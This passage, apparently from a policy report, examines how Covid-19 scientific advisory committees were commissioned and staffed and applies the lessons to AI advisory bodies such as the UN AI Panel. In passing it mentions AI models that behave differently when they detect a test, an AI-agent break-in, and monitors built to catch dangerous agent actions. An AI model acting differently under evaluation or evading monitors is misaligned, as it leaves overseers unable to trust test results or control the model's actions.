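The interviews also show that advisers did different jobs. Some boards produced evidence, some recommended measures, and some oversaw how officials carried them out. Colman and colleagues want governments to publish a "roadmap of responsibilities, tasks and procedures". Only a quarter of the 84 people they invited took part, including one German and two Swedes, so the interviews are better evidence of the kinds of confusion that existed than of how common each was.

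Hallett prefers "informed by the science", though she admits it also leaves out the other considerations behind a decision. A fuller explanation would name the minister who made it and give the other reasons for it.

### Advice that vanished

Information flowed from SAGE to ministers but not back. Vallance and Whitty carried the advice to the government and, according to Edmunds, were "scrupulous" about not reporting private government discussions to SAGE. This protected the scientists from political influence, but it also left them unaware of what happened to their work. Rubin said that SAGE or SPI-B advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Lucy Yardley, his co-chair, called it guesswork to say which decisions the advice had affected.

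The situation was similar elsewhere in Britain. A member of the Welsh advisory group said he knew he had finished a job mainly because the questions stopped. Scotland's Chief Medical Officer, who was supposed to connect the Scottish group with ministers, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020.

Feedback would have helped the modellers' morale and given them a chance to correct how the government used their work. In autumn 2020, SPI-M-O's modellers drafted worst-case scenarios, which describe how bad things could realistically get if nobody acted. The government treated these drafts as forecasts when it argued publicly for a second lockdown, and the press attacked the modellers when events turned out differently. If officials had told the modellers how they planned to use the scenarios, the modellers could have objected or supplied a forecast instead.

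Hallett recommends that lead officials report back to the advisory groups. This feedback could turn into pressure to give more convenient answers. To limit that danger, officials could report in writing after the group has completed its advice, and cover how the government used the work rather than whether ministers liked it.

### Can useful advice be neutral?

Governments usually tell advisers to stick to the facts and leave the values to politicians. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk argues that advisers can't keep moral and political judgements entirely out of their advice and still be useful, by which she means helping a democratic government to set and reach its goals.

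Her main argument is that because evidence is never complete, an adviser has to judge when it is strong enough to act on, and this depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose, for example, that a needless precaution does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 9. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from taking the precaution and 9*p* from doing nothing. The precaution is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a missed danger does only 3 units of harm, the threshold rises to 25%. Two advisers who agree that the probability is 15% would therefore give opposite advice if their values led one to weigh a missed danger at 9 units and the other at 3.

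American advice on masks is one of Pamuk's examples. In February and March 2020, officials did not know how well masks would slow the spread of the virus, and they feared a shortage for health workers. They told the public that masks did not work and asked people not to buy them, without mentioning the uncertainty or the trade-off. When they reversed the advice in April, many people did not accept the new message.

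An adviser who tries to avoid such judgements by reporting only well-supported findings may leave out an unlikely disaster that the decision-maker would care about a great deal. Even a summary requires a judgement about which findings matter, and words such as "harm" and "risk" imply that something is bad.

The American vaccine advisory committee made its values explicit. Its preliminary advice put essential workers ahead of older people, partly because more of those workers came from minorities that the pandemic had hit hardest. The committee called the difference in expected deaths "minimal". Critics pointed out that the difference was thousands of lives, according to the government's own data. Because the committee met in public and published its reasoning, outsiders could find and criticise this judgement, and the committee quickly moved people over 75 up the list.

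Pamuk concludes that no committee can solve the problem internally. She wants advisory committees to start a public debate rather than settle it, and to publish dissenting opinions. Her critics could reply that politicians would simply choose whichever opinion suited them. She admits she cannot refute this without evidence on how politicians behave under different arrangements, and there is almost no such evidence. Her pandemic cases illustrate her argument but do not test her remedy.

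The paradox is convincing, but a good commission can make it less severe. A minister can state what the advice is for and which mistake would be worse, and the advisers can show how their answer changes under other values. Pamuk accepts that advice would be straightforward with one adviser and one decision-maker who could explain her priorities. A national minister's commission comes fairly close to that, but a report for all United Nations members does not, because they don't agree on which mistakes are worse.

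### Do governments appoint advisers to take the blame?

In *Bespoke scapegoats*, Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023) offer a more cynical account of why so many governments created ad hoc scientific bodies for Covid-19 when they already had public health agencies. They argue that politicians in a long crisis need somebody to blame for unpopular policies and failures. Permanent experts make poor scapegoats because they limit what ministers can do and can criticise them in public. A government can choose the members and questions of an ad hoc body, and dissolve it if it causes trouble.

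They apply this theory to the United States, the UK, Sweden, Italy, Poland and Uganda. Poland fits it best. In January 2022, 13 of the 17 members of the Prime Minister's Medical Council resigned, protesting that the government ignored their recommendations. A week later the Prime Minister abolished the council and created another with 29 members.

But even Poland does not fit the theory well. The mass resignation was the kind of public criticism that an ad hoc body is supposed to make unlikely. The new council also included social and economic experts, whom critics in other countries wanted added to purely medical committees. And Poland had no such council in spring 2020, when its government imposed some of its harshest restrictions and most needed a scapegoat.

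The British case is weaker. Koppl and colleagues count SAGE as ad hoc, though they acknowledge that SAGE committees are an established part of British government. Vallance called its first Covid-19 meeting two months before the lockdown, when ministers had no unpopular policy to excuse. Koppl and colleagues also treat the officials who attended as a means of control, but Hallett heard evidence that these officials mainly listened and reported back. She complained that the advisers knew too little about the government's aims.

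Sweden, the exception, created no ad hoc body. Koppl and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of its coalition government, which had bound itself to a detailed agreement with two other parties. They add that the existing Public Health Agency was also a convenient scapegoat. If a government can avoid blame both by creating a new body and by declining to, the theory is hard to refute. The study, which they call exploratory, used the six cases to develop its hypotheses, so those cases cannot also confirm them.

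There is good evidence, including interviews by Colman and colleagues, that ministers hid behind their advisers. There is much less evidence that they appointed advisers for that purpose, since a government facing a new virus also needs expertise. A designer can guard against blame-shifting without knowing the motive. Koppl and colleagues recommend relying on existing institutions where possible and having the legislature vet the members of any new body. A public record of ministers' questions and the advisers' answers would also help, because it would show when ministers had gone against the advice or never asked for it.

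### The UN Panel's open procedures

The UN Panel chooses the subjects of its thematic briefs, and the UN General Assembly's resolution gives governments no formal way to commission one. The co-chairs meet with the Assembly partly to "hear views", but the resolution does not require the Panel to respond to those views. The resolution also contains no rules of procedure and no process for writing them.

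Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, explains the omission in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel that might allow political influence. The two sides could not agree, so they adopted a vague text. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out these rules themselves.

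The secretariat is also a compromise. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to give the job to the UN's digital technology office and wanted to draw on several UN agencies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, that office now coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from two other agencies. The secretariat may also give "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, so it would help if the Panel defined what that includes.

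The Panel has improvised its working methods, which the co-chairs described to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups they wanted to join, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over its content. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the Panel added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions.

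These arrangements address a problem at SAGE, where links between modellers and behavioural scientists were at first "non-existent". They do not settle how governments may put questions to the Panel. At the June meeting, the European Union suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, from education to cybersecurity. The Group of 77, the developing-country bloc, asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", although the resolution calls for a non-prescriptive one. The EU also asked how the Panel would, without overstepping its mandate, tell governments that its findings clearly required a response.

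That last question is an example of Pamuk's paradox. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. But Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel had picked out the findings that matter for policy. Choosing those findings requires some view of what governments ought to care about. The Panel could reasonably set out several responses with their likely effects and say which value judgements favour each.

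The Panel could also borrow the British triage system without giving up its independence. Governments would send requests to a single address, and the Panel would publish them with a short reason for accepting or declining each one. It would remain free to choose other subjects. Its first brief, on loss of control after the Hugging Face break-in, covered a topic that the EU's list did not name. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence, and written procedures would help to answer that objection.

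Procedures will not persuade governments that reject the mandate altogether. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The government with the most influence over the leading AI companies may therefore never consult it.

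### What others proposed

Earlier proposals gave governments a larger role. A 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed two assessments. The UN would run a broad one with heavy involvement from member states, and independent scientists would write a narrower yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments settled on a similar division, in which the UN Panel covers AI broadly and the International AI Safety Report has the narrower scope. But the UN Panel lacks the state involvement that the Carnegie paper proposed.

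A submission from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a channel for governments. An advisory council of 40 member states would sit beside an expert committee of 15 to 20 people, with four working groups below them. The council could have collected and ranked governments' questions. It could also have steered the experts away from awkward subjects, which was why richer countries objected to a government channel. The present design protects the Panel's choice of topics but connects it less closely to the people who must act on its findings.

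### The EU panel's alerts and the institutes' changing remits

The EU's scientific panel has a stronger link to decision-makers through its alerts to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, which would give the developer extra duties. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model.

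The panel can therefore advise on its own initiative and has a recipient designated in law, which SAGE's sub-groups never had. It can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, which partly makes up for the panel's lack of direct access. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert. A deadline for a written reply would stop alerts from disappearing into the black hole that Rubin described.

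The British and American institutes are closer still to their governments, which can change the institutes' work without new legislation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It directed the institute towards serious threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute was also renamed, and its new remit included assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

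Governments are entitled to set priorities for their own staff, and a narrower remit can make an office more effective, but the subjects it drops may go uncovered. When the British government removed communications from SPI-B's remit in 2020, it confused the science behind public messages with the messages themselves. Hallett found that this contributed to a fragmented approach and that the government underused the group. A government that narrows an AI institute's remit should say which other body will cover the subjects it removes.

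### Who would assess a slowdown?

Like lockdown in early March 2020, slowing AI development is a drastic option that some experts take seriously and others think politically impossible. It has become harder to dismiss because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and other company leaders backed him.

None of the AI bodies described earlier is explicitly instructed to assess it. The British and American institutes test models, the EU panel's alerts concern particular models, and the International AI Safety Report avoids specific policy recommendations. The United Nations answers the question of whether the UN Panel seeks to slow innovation by saying only that the Panel does not regulate or prescribe policy.

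That answer leaves open the more useful question of whether a body should analyse a slowdown, which it can do without advocating one. It could examine how governments would verify that companies had complied, what safety researchers could do with the extra time, which benefits would arrive later, and whether developers elsewhere would catch up. The UN Panel's mandate to assess opportunities, risks and impacts seems wide enough for this, although the Panel is limited to synthesising existing research and cannot consider military uses. The obstacle may be the one Edmunds described, that experts avoid a subject because they doubt governments want to hear about it.

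A national government could remove the doubt by commissioning the analysis of a slowdown, preferably alongside an equally serious study of continuing at the current pace. The government should say that its request implies no support for either option. Company leaders' proposals should count as options to test, since a slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead.

### From a vague question to a usable commission

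AI agents are a likely subject of vague requests for advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls them "a governance step change" in its preliminary report, and a minister who reads that may well ask, "How worried should we be about AI agents?" Advisers could answer with anything from a paragraph to a book, and might not help the minister either way.

The secretariat should begin by asking what the minister has to decide. Suppose the benefits department wants AI agents to update claimants' records, and the social security minister must decide within ten weeks whether an official has to approve each change. The commission could then read as follows.

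| Part of the commission | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the department may let AI agents change claimants' records without an official approving each change |
| Responsibility | The minister asks through the secretariat, receives the answer and takes the decision |
| Main question | How often do the agents now on offer make wrong or unauthorised changes, how many would present checks catch, and what is the worst realistic failure? |
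| Options | Unsupervised use, approval of each change, a six-month trial in one office, or no use; the advisers may add others, including any that ministers have rejected |
| Type of answer | An estimate for current agents, kept separate from "what if" scenarios for more capable ones |
| Value judgement | The minister considers a missed danger nine times as costly as a needless precaution; the advisers also show the result if it is three times as costly |
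| Evidence | The department supplies records from its pilot and the developer gives testers access; the advisers report any refusal |
| Timing | First findings in three weeks and a full answer in eight; new tests if the developer replaces the model |
| Feedback | Within a month of the decision, the department tells the advisers in writing how it used their work and why it departed from any of it |

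The original question probably also covered jobs, crime and loss of control. The secretariat should log each of these as a separate request and send it to a group that can answer it.

Suppose the advisers put the chance of a serious failure in the first year at 15%, and requiring an official's approval would prevent it. By the earlier calculation, the minister's own weighting justifies the requirement at any probability above 10%, while the alternative weighting justifies it only above 25%. Under the line on value judgements, the advisers are responsible for the 15% estimate, and the minister has to defend the choice between the two thresholds.

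## Choosing the mix of disciplines

No single kind of expert could answer the benefits department's commission on AI agents. The work involves testing the agents, judging whether officials would really check each change before approving it, and knowing what the department owes a claimant who loses money by mistake. A body made up only of machine-learning researchers would have to guess at the last two or leave them out. Anyone setting up an advisory body therefore needs a way to describe its mix of disciplines and some idea of what a different mix would change.

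### Who sat on the pandemic committees

In *Governance of the Covid-19 response*, Rajan, Koch and colleagues (2020) classified the members of Covid-19 task forces in 24 countries. They searched government websites, official documents and press reports, and gave each member one label based on their current job or specialism. For example, a doctor who now worked in public health counted as a public health specialist. At least two of them classified the members independently and then compared their results.

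The scientists on these task forces were mainly virologists and epidemiologists. Spain's committee consisted of three infectious disease specialists and three epidemiologists. Of all the countries in the table, only Guinea, Italy and Switzerland had a member labelled as an economist. Only six had a sociologist, anthropologist, psychologist or other social scientist, and three of those were Chad, Guinea and Haiti, so breadth did not depend on national wealth. Even among the medical members, Rajan and colleagues found few specialists in mental health, child health or chronic disease, although lockdowns affected all three.

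They call their analysis rapid and imperfect, and its table mixes bodies with very different jobs. For seven countries it lists only government officials. Germany's entry is a crisis unit drawn from six ministries, and Britain's are NERVTAG and two other specialist committees, but not SAGE. One Italian technology task force had more than 70 members, including 13 economists and 11 lawyers. The finding describes the typical scientific committee of April 2020 fairly well, but it is less informative about the full range of advice a government received.

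Braun and colleagues made a more detailed count of German committees active between 2021 and 2023. They screened 984 documents, mostly answers to parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests, and found six temporary committees, one national and five in the states.

| Committee | Members | Disciplines | Disciplines divided by members | Biomedical share | Interviews analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
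| National government | 19 | 10 | 53% | 68% | 3 |
| Bavaria | 14 | 10 | 71% | 36% | 1 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 12 | 9 | 75% | 8% | 0 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 7 | 6 | 86% | 71% | 0 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 10 | 8 | 80% | 50% | 2 |
| Thuringia | 13 | 11 | 85% | 15% | 5 |

The study's summary describes the committees as dominated by academic experts, "especially from bio-medical disciplines", but its table shows a biomedical majority on only two of the six, the national committee and the one in Rhineland-Palatinate. Schleswig-Holstein's was evenly split. Based on the table's percentages, 31 of the 75 members across all six committees were biomedical, or 41%. The text also describes the national committee as the most biomedical, although the table gives Rhineland-Palatinate a slightly higher share.

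The shares also depend on which disciplines count as biomedical. Braun and colleagues counted virologists, immunologists, pharmacologists and medical practitioners, among others, but their list does not include epidemiology. Adding it could raise some of the shares.

Haste in the first weeks of the crisis can't be the whole reason for narrow committees. North Rhine-Westphalia's committee started during those weeks, in April 2020, and had only one biomedical member. The national committee started in December 2021, when the effects on schools and businesses were widely known, and was still 68% biomedical.

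### Two ways to measure variety

The German study measures variety by dividing the number of disciplines by the number of members. The national committee scores 10/19, or 53%. Rhineland-Palatinate scores 6/7, or 86%, the highest of the six, even though it has the highest biomedical share. The measure favors small committees, since a committee of one would score 100%, and it counts a virologist and an immunologist as no more alike than a virologist and an economist.

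A second measure, the Gini heterogeneity index, takes account of how many members each discipline has. Capano, Casula and colleagues (2023), in *A new typology for comparing scientific advisory committees*, used it for advisory boards in the Italian regions. To calculate it, take each discipline's share of the members, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one:

G = 1 − (f₁² + f₂² + … + fₖ²)

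Here f₁ is the share of the first discipline, and k is the number of categories in the coding scheme. G is the probability that two random draws from the membership list produce different disciplines, when the same person can be drawn twice. If everyone has the same discipline, G is 0. Squaring gives extra weight to large groups, so one dominant discipline pulls the score down. G cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, so Capano and colleagues multiply it by k/(k − 1) to give a perfectly even spread a score of 1.

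Suppose a government appoints a twelve-member AI board with eight machine-learning researchers, two lawyers and two social scientists, neither an economist. Dividing disciplines by members gives 3/12, or 25%. The squared shares for the index are 64/144, 4/144 and 4/144, which sum to 72/144, so G is 0.5.

The last step requires a list of categories, and a workable list for AI has nine: computing, natural sciences, health, law and governance, economics, other social sciences, philosophy, journalism, and safety engineering. With k = 9, the normalised score is 0.5 × 9/8, or 0.56. If the analyst counted only the three disciplines present, the score would be 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75, because the missing disciplines would not lower it. The analyst should therefore choose the list before looking at the members.

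The index can also miss a concentration if the categories are too fine. Rhineland-Palatinate had seven members from six disciplines, so one discipline must have had two members and the others one each. That gives a G of 1 − 9/49, or 0.82, which makes the committee look very varied. Putting all five biomedical members into one category lowers G to 0.45 at most. The index therefore detects a dominant group only if the coder has put its members in the same category. The Italian study could detect medical dominance because it put all medical doctors into one category.

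The same trick would work for the invented AI board. Classifying its eight machine-learning researchers evenly under four subfields would raise the first measure from 25% to 50% and G from 0.5 to 0.83, without adding any members. An advisory body that publishes a diversity score should also publish the counts behind it, so that outsiders can regroup them.

### Did mixed boards work differently?

Capano and colleagues found 31 scientific boards, with 508 members in all, that Italy's twenty regions had set up in 2020. They used CVs to sort the members into 13 fields and recorded whether each person came from inside the regional government or health service. They then divided the boards into four types, according to whether insiders or outsiders predominated and whether the members' expertise was similar or mixed. Medicine was not the predominant field on 14 of the boards.

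One study treats a board's composition as the result of what the government wants. Ministers who want control appoint insiders, and ministers who see the pandemic as purely a health problem appoint people with similar expertise. The researchers expected mixed boards to argue more and give broader advice, and they surveyed board members in spring 2022. The table shows how many respondents rated their own board as influential, and how many rated it as more harmonious than conflictual.

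| Type of board | Boards | Rated influential | Rated harmonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, similar expertise | 11 | 15 of 22 (68%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Insiders, mixed expertise | 15 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Outsiders, similar expertise | 3 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Outsiders, mixed expertise | 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Among insider boards, those with mixed expertise appeared more harmonious than those with similar expertise, contrary to the prediction. Capano and colleagues still describe their expectations about harmony as substantially confirmed, at least as a possible trend. Mixed expertise didn't seem to broaden the advice. About 38% of respondents from mixed insider boards reported giving strategic and communications advice as well as technical advice, compared with 39% from insider boards with similar expertise.

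But the survey can't support a ranking of the four types, so it can't show that mixed boards get on better or that variety has no cost. Only 67 people completed it, a response rate of 13.4%, and at least six boards are missing altogether. All the answers for mixed boards of outsiders come from one board. If three of the 22 respondents on insider boards with similar expertise had answered differently about harmony, that type would have moved ahead of the mixed one. Members who felt influential may also have been keener to reply, and a member's sense of influence is weak evidence that the government acted on the advice. Capano and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are not representative and that they cannot claim any correlation.

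The German interviews don't settle the matter either. Braun and colleagues invited 60 committee members and obtained eleven usable interviews. None were with members from Rhineland-Palatinate, which had the most biomedical committee, or North Rhine-Westphalia, which had the least, so the interviews don't allow the most useful comparison. Several interviewees valued the mix of disciplines. One recalled that someone from economics, law or psychiatry could find an overlooked side to a question that had seemed purely virological.

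Critics of narrow committees have made bolder claims. In 2020 a commentary in The Conversation described SAGE as heavily skewed towards medicine and repeated a suggestion that its lack of social scientists, engineers and logistics experts was linked to deaths in care homes and missed testing targets. It gave no evidence that such members would have changed either outcome. Pickersgill (2026), in *Multidisciplinarity is vital to pandemic management and preparedness*, argues more specifically that sociologists could have warned officials that a measure would work differently in different places. They study how people fit new rules into their daily routines, and why communities that healthcare has harmed may distrust it. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a decision that such a warning changed.

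The Scottish advisory group included epidemiologists, virologists, behavioural scientists and public health experts, but had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics. Hallett thought experts in those fields "would likely have added extra evidence and context".

The main argument for including many disciplines is that a committee will often overlook problems that none of its members has studied. This is a good enough reason to appoint an economist to a body that will advise on closing businesses, but nobody has measured how often such an appointment improves the eventual decision.

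### The UN Panel's forty members

The same method works for AI bodies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives a short biography of each of the UN Panel's forty members. The count below uses the invented board's nine categories and a rule close to the one in the 24-country study. Each member goes into one category, based on the main subject of their current work as described in their biography. Computing includes AI, data science, human-computer interaction, and the management of AI research or products.

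| Category | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing | 33 |
| Natural sciences | 2 |
| Health | 1 |
| Law and governance | 1 |
| Other social sciences | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Economics | 0 |
| Safety engineering | 0 |

Computing therefore accounts for 83% of the Panel, a larger share than biomedicine had on any of the six German committees. The Panel has 7 disciplines among its 40 members, a ratio of 18%. Its normalised heterogeneity index is 0.35, well below the invented board's 0.56, even though two-thirds of that board were machine-learning researchers.

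Three members are hard to assign to one discipline. Leslie Teo, counted under computing, leads the development of a language model in Singapore but used to be chief economist of GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Awa Bousso Dramé, also counted under computing, works on AI but runs a company called CoastGIS. Moving Teo to economics and Dramé to natural sciences would cut computing to 31 members and raise the index to 0.44. Bilal Mateen, counted under health, is a physician by training and Chief AI Officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Moving only him to computing would bring computing to 34 members and lower the index to 0.31. In either case, more than three-quarters of the Panel works in computing.

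Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* gives a different impression, reporting that the members' expertise ranged from machine learning to data governance, cybersecurity, public health, child development and human rights. Both descriptions are accurate, because a list of fields includes every subject that at least one member knows, and several of these subjects may each have only one expert on the panel.

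The count does understate the Panel's range. Hoda Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova are computer scientists whose university posts also cover societal computing and public affairs, and several of their colleagues study how people use AI. They know a good deal about AI's social effects. The biographies are also too short to list everything a person knows. However, a computer scientist who studies unfair algorithms would usually use different methods from a labour economist or a lawyer.

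Even so, the gaps matter for the Panel's work. Its first report covered the economy, but only Teo's biography mentions economics. Its first thematic brief dealt with a break-in by AI agents, but only Lior Rokach's biography mentions cybersecurity. The Panel divided its work among seven working groups and has seven members from outside computing. If each of those members joined a different group, every group would have one.

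The International AI Safety Report is harder to classify by discipline, because its writers, contributors and nominated reviewers differ in how much they influence the text. Counting the disciplines of each chapter's writers would be most useful, since a chapter on jobs with no economist among its writers would be a clearer problem than a shortage of economists overall. The equivalent for the British and American AI institutes is a count of staff by discipline. The institutes can fill a gap by hiring, whereas the UN Panel's members have three-year terms.

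### Breadth and size

Adding members can fill gaps in a committee, but it leaves each member less time to speak. Christopher Whitty, who co-chaired SAGE, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that including "every possible representative group" could have made the group "impossibly large" and would have left those present with less opportunity to challenge one another. In a two-hour meeting, twelve members can speak for ten minutes each, while forty have three minutes each, which is enough to state a view but hardly enough to defend it. Some of the German interviewees also complained that large committees took longer than necessary to agree.

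Hallett recognised the danger but still saw a need for balance among the people who attend. The German figures support her, because larger committees there were not consistently broader. Thuringia's committee had 11 disciplines in 13 seats, while the national committee had 10 in 19. A government can therefore broaden a committee by changing who sits on it.

Replacing two of the eight machine-learning researchers on the invented twelve-member AI board with safety engineers would raise the normalised index from 0.56 to 0.75. Replacing two more with computer security specialists would leave the index unchanged, because machine learning and computer security both count as computing, but the board could answer questions it couldn't before. The index is therefore useful for spotting a lopsided body, but it is a poor target.

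Whitty had another objection, which a better choice of members can't resolve. According to Triggle, in *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*, Whitty told the Inquiry that adding two economists to SAGE would have produced "a competent scientific body with two economists". He didn't think SAGE's members, himself included, were competent to assure the government that they had considered the economic problem, and he wanted someone else to do that work separately.

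Two economists can't provide a full economic assessment, but they can still be useful. Even one can notice that a proposal leaves out its effect on small firms and explain which kind of study would measure it. Producing and checking that study takes a team. A designer should therefore decide whether each discipline is there to spot omissions or to provide a full assessment. One or two members are enough to spot omissions, but if the answer depends mostly on economics, the government should also commission a group of economists.

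AI safety advisory bodies should keep a strong technical core, because most of their questions begin with what a system can do. A body of economists and lawyers with two machine-learning researchers could notice that a proposed rule is technically naive, but it couldn't reliably judge whether a developer's safeguards work.

SAGE could also limit its size by choosing scientists to suit each meeting's questions, a flexibility that Hallett considered an advantage. A panel with fixed members can get some of this benefit by inviting outside specialists to work on a single brief.

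### Matching disciplines to questions

Choosing fields based on the questions the body will have to answer is more practical than listing desirable ones, because such lists tend to grow until they include every discipline.

| Question | Discipline needed | What other members might miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Machine learning and statistics | A good test score may reflect test questions that the model saw in training |
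| Could someone steal the model, or could it break into other systems? | Computer security | Attackers look for the weakest point, which may be a supplier or an employee |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | Biology | Written instructions may omit the laboratory skills that are hardest to acquire |
| Who would gain or lose from a restriction? | Economics | Compliance costs may drive out small firms and strengthen the largest developers |
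| Can the government demand the evidence, and who is liable for harm? | Law | A recommendation may need powers that the government lacks |
| Will people supervise the system properly? | Psychology | Officials who approve hundreds of correct changes may stop reading them |
| How likely are several safeguards to fail together? | Safety engineering | Safeguards that look separate may share a weakness |
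| Which harms are acceptable, and to whom? | Philosophy and ethics | A total can hide the fact that one group bears most of the harm |

Machine learning, computer security and safety engineering provide technical expertise in how AI systems are built, tested, secured and controlled. A body can therefore be too narrow even in its technical expertise, just as the pandemic task forces were too narrow within medicine. Economics, law and psychology provide societal expertise in how people, economies, laws and institutions affect a technology and are affected by it.

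Safety engineering is probably the easiest of these to forget, because its specialists mostly work in other industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals. They study how several small failures lead to an accident, and how to design a system so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. Suppose a developer uses two monitors to catch dangerous actions by an AI agent, and each misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both monitors will miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. But if the developer built both monitors on the same model, they may tend to miss the same actions, and both could miss as many as 1 in 100. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A machine-learning researcher could then test how much the two monitors' mistakes overlap.

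Experience from other industries has limits. A safety engineer may be used to components with well-known failure rates, but developers replace AI models every few months, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The engineer's methods for finding shared weaknesses apply to AI better than the failure statistics do.

A designer can test a proposed membership by taking five or six likely requests for advice and naming the member who would answer each part. If no member could answer a part, the body needs another member, an outside specialist or a narrower mandate. If the same member would answer every social question, that person has too much responsibility, and the body has little protection if they are wrong or leave.

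The UN Panel would probably need outside help to publish a useful brief on slowing AI development. Its computing members could judge what safety researchers might do with the extra time. But predicting whether developers elsewhere would catch up requires economics, and checking that companies had paused requires computer security and international law. The members' biographies mention one former chief economist, one cybersecurity researcher and nobody with legal training.

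## Connecting technical work with social and economic analysis

Even if the UN Panel brought in an economist and a lawyer for a brief on slowing AI development, each might write a separate chapter and not talk to the computer scientists until the drafts were finished. Something similar happened in Britain in 2020. SAGE had both modellers and behavioural scientists, but at first the two groups hardly worked together, and the government's economists worked elsewhere.

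### Modellers and behavioural scientists

An epidemic model needs assumptions about how many people someone meets in a day and how far that number falls when the government tells everyone to stay at home. SPI-M-O's modellers made these assumptions, and SPI-B's members studied such behaviour professionally. Yet Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described the links between the two groups as "non-existent initially". Hallett explains that many advisory groups existed only during emergencies, so their members had no earlier working relationships. Cooperation depended on individuals. SPI-M-O worked well with NERVTAG, and both had grown out of standing committees.

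Including an epidemiologist among SPI-B's 48 experts was not enough to connect its behavioural advice with the modelling. James Rubin, SPI-B's first chair, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the epidemiologist had only "a watching brief", and confirmed that SPI-B supplied no behavioural data for the models. Mark Woolhouse, a modeller, had told the Inquiry that behavioural science "is not predictive". Rubin partly agreed, saying that nobody could predict that 38% of people would follow a rule next week, but that his group could say what would make people more or less likely to follow it.

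Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London, told the Inquiry that very few models were designed to predict changes in behaviour, because scientists lacked a good quantitative understanding of them. Most models held behaviour constant until the government intervened.

The two groups could have done useful work without an exact percentage. Modellers can run a model with high, medium and low compliance, and behavioural scientists can judge which run is most plausible and what would change compliance. Rubin's example was people who can't afford to stay at home when they are ill. If he was right, a modeller could have estimated how many infections sick pay would prevent. The two groups did cooperate on CoMix, a survey of how many contacts people had each day, which John Edmunds ran and Rubin helped to design.

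These links did not last, and the same gap reappeared even though many people still remembered the first one. In the 2022 outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox, "the modellers, the clinicians and the behavioural experts were somewhat siloed", according to evidence Hallett quotes. She calls the problem systemic and wants the groups' chairs to arrange shared members and exchange papers. Her evidence is testimony from participants, and nobody has measured how much the separation harmed the advice.

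### "Behavioural fatigue"

At a Downing Street press conference on 9 March 2020, Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, explained why the government was not yet imposing stricter measures. He said the measures would have to last through the peak of the epidemic and that, if they began too early, people would "understandably get fatigue". He made a similar argument on 12 March.

The argument for waiting makes sense if people have a fixed amount of patience. Suppose they will tolerate restrictions for twelve weeks, and the worst of the epidemic falls between weeks 6 and 14. If restrictions start in week 0, people stop complying in week 12, before the worst is over. Starting in week 4 would keep restrictions working until week 16 and save lives. But if people can comply for longer, or if complying becomes easier with practice, this reason for waiting disappears.

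That was a question for behavioural scientists, but the idea of "behavioural fatigue" does not seem to have come from the government's own group, SPI-B. Robert West, a member of SPI-B, said the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and did not exist in the scientific literature, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*. Choosing which measures would reduce transmission was outside SPI-B's remit. On 13 February, Rubin had advised SAGE that public messages should be clear and stress personal responsibility and the effectiveness of protective behaviour. Others therefore decided the timing, and nobody was clearly responsible for the behavioural assumption behind it.

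David Halpern, who led the Behavioural Insights Team, another group advising the government on behaviour, described the evidence of the time in an article for the team. An early review by Rubin and colleagues had found that compliance with quarantine tended to be very high. Records from American cities in 1918 and 1919 suggested that compliance weakened only in later lockdowns. Halpern's team had also advised that most people would comply. He did not think the idea of fatigue was absurd, since people do abandon diets and stop taking medicine once they feel better, but he pointed out that other difficult behaviours become habits.

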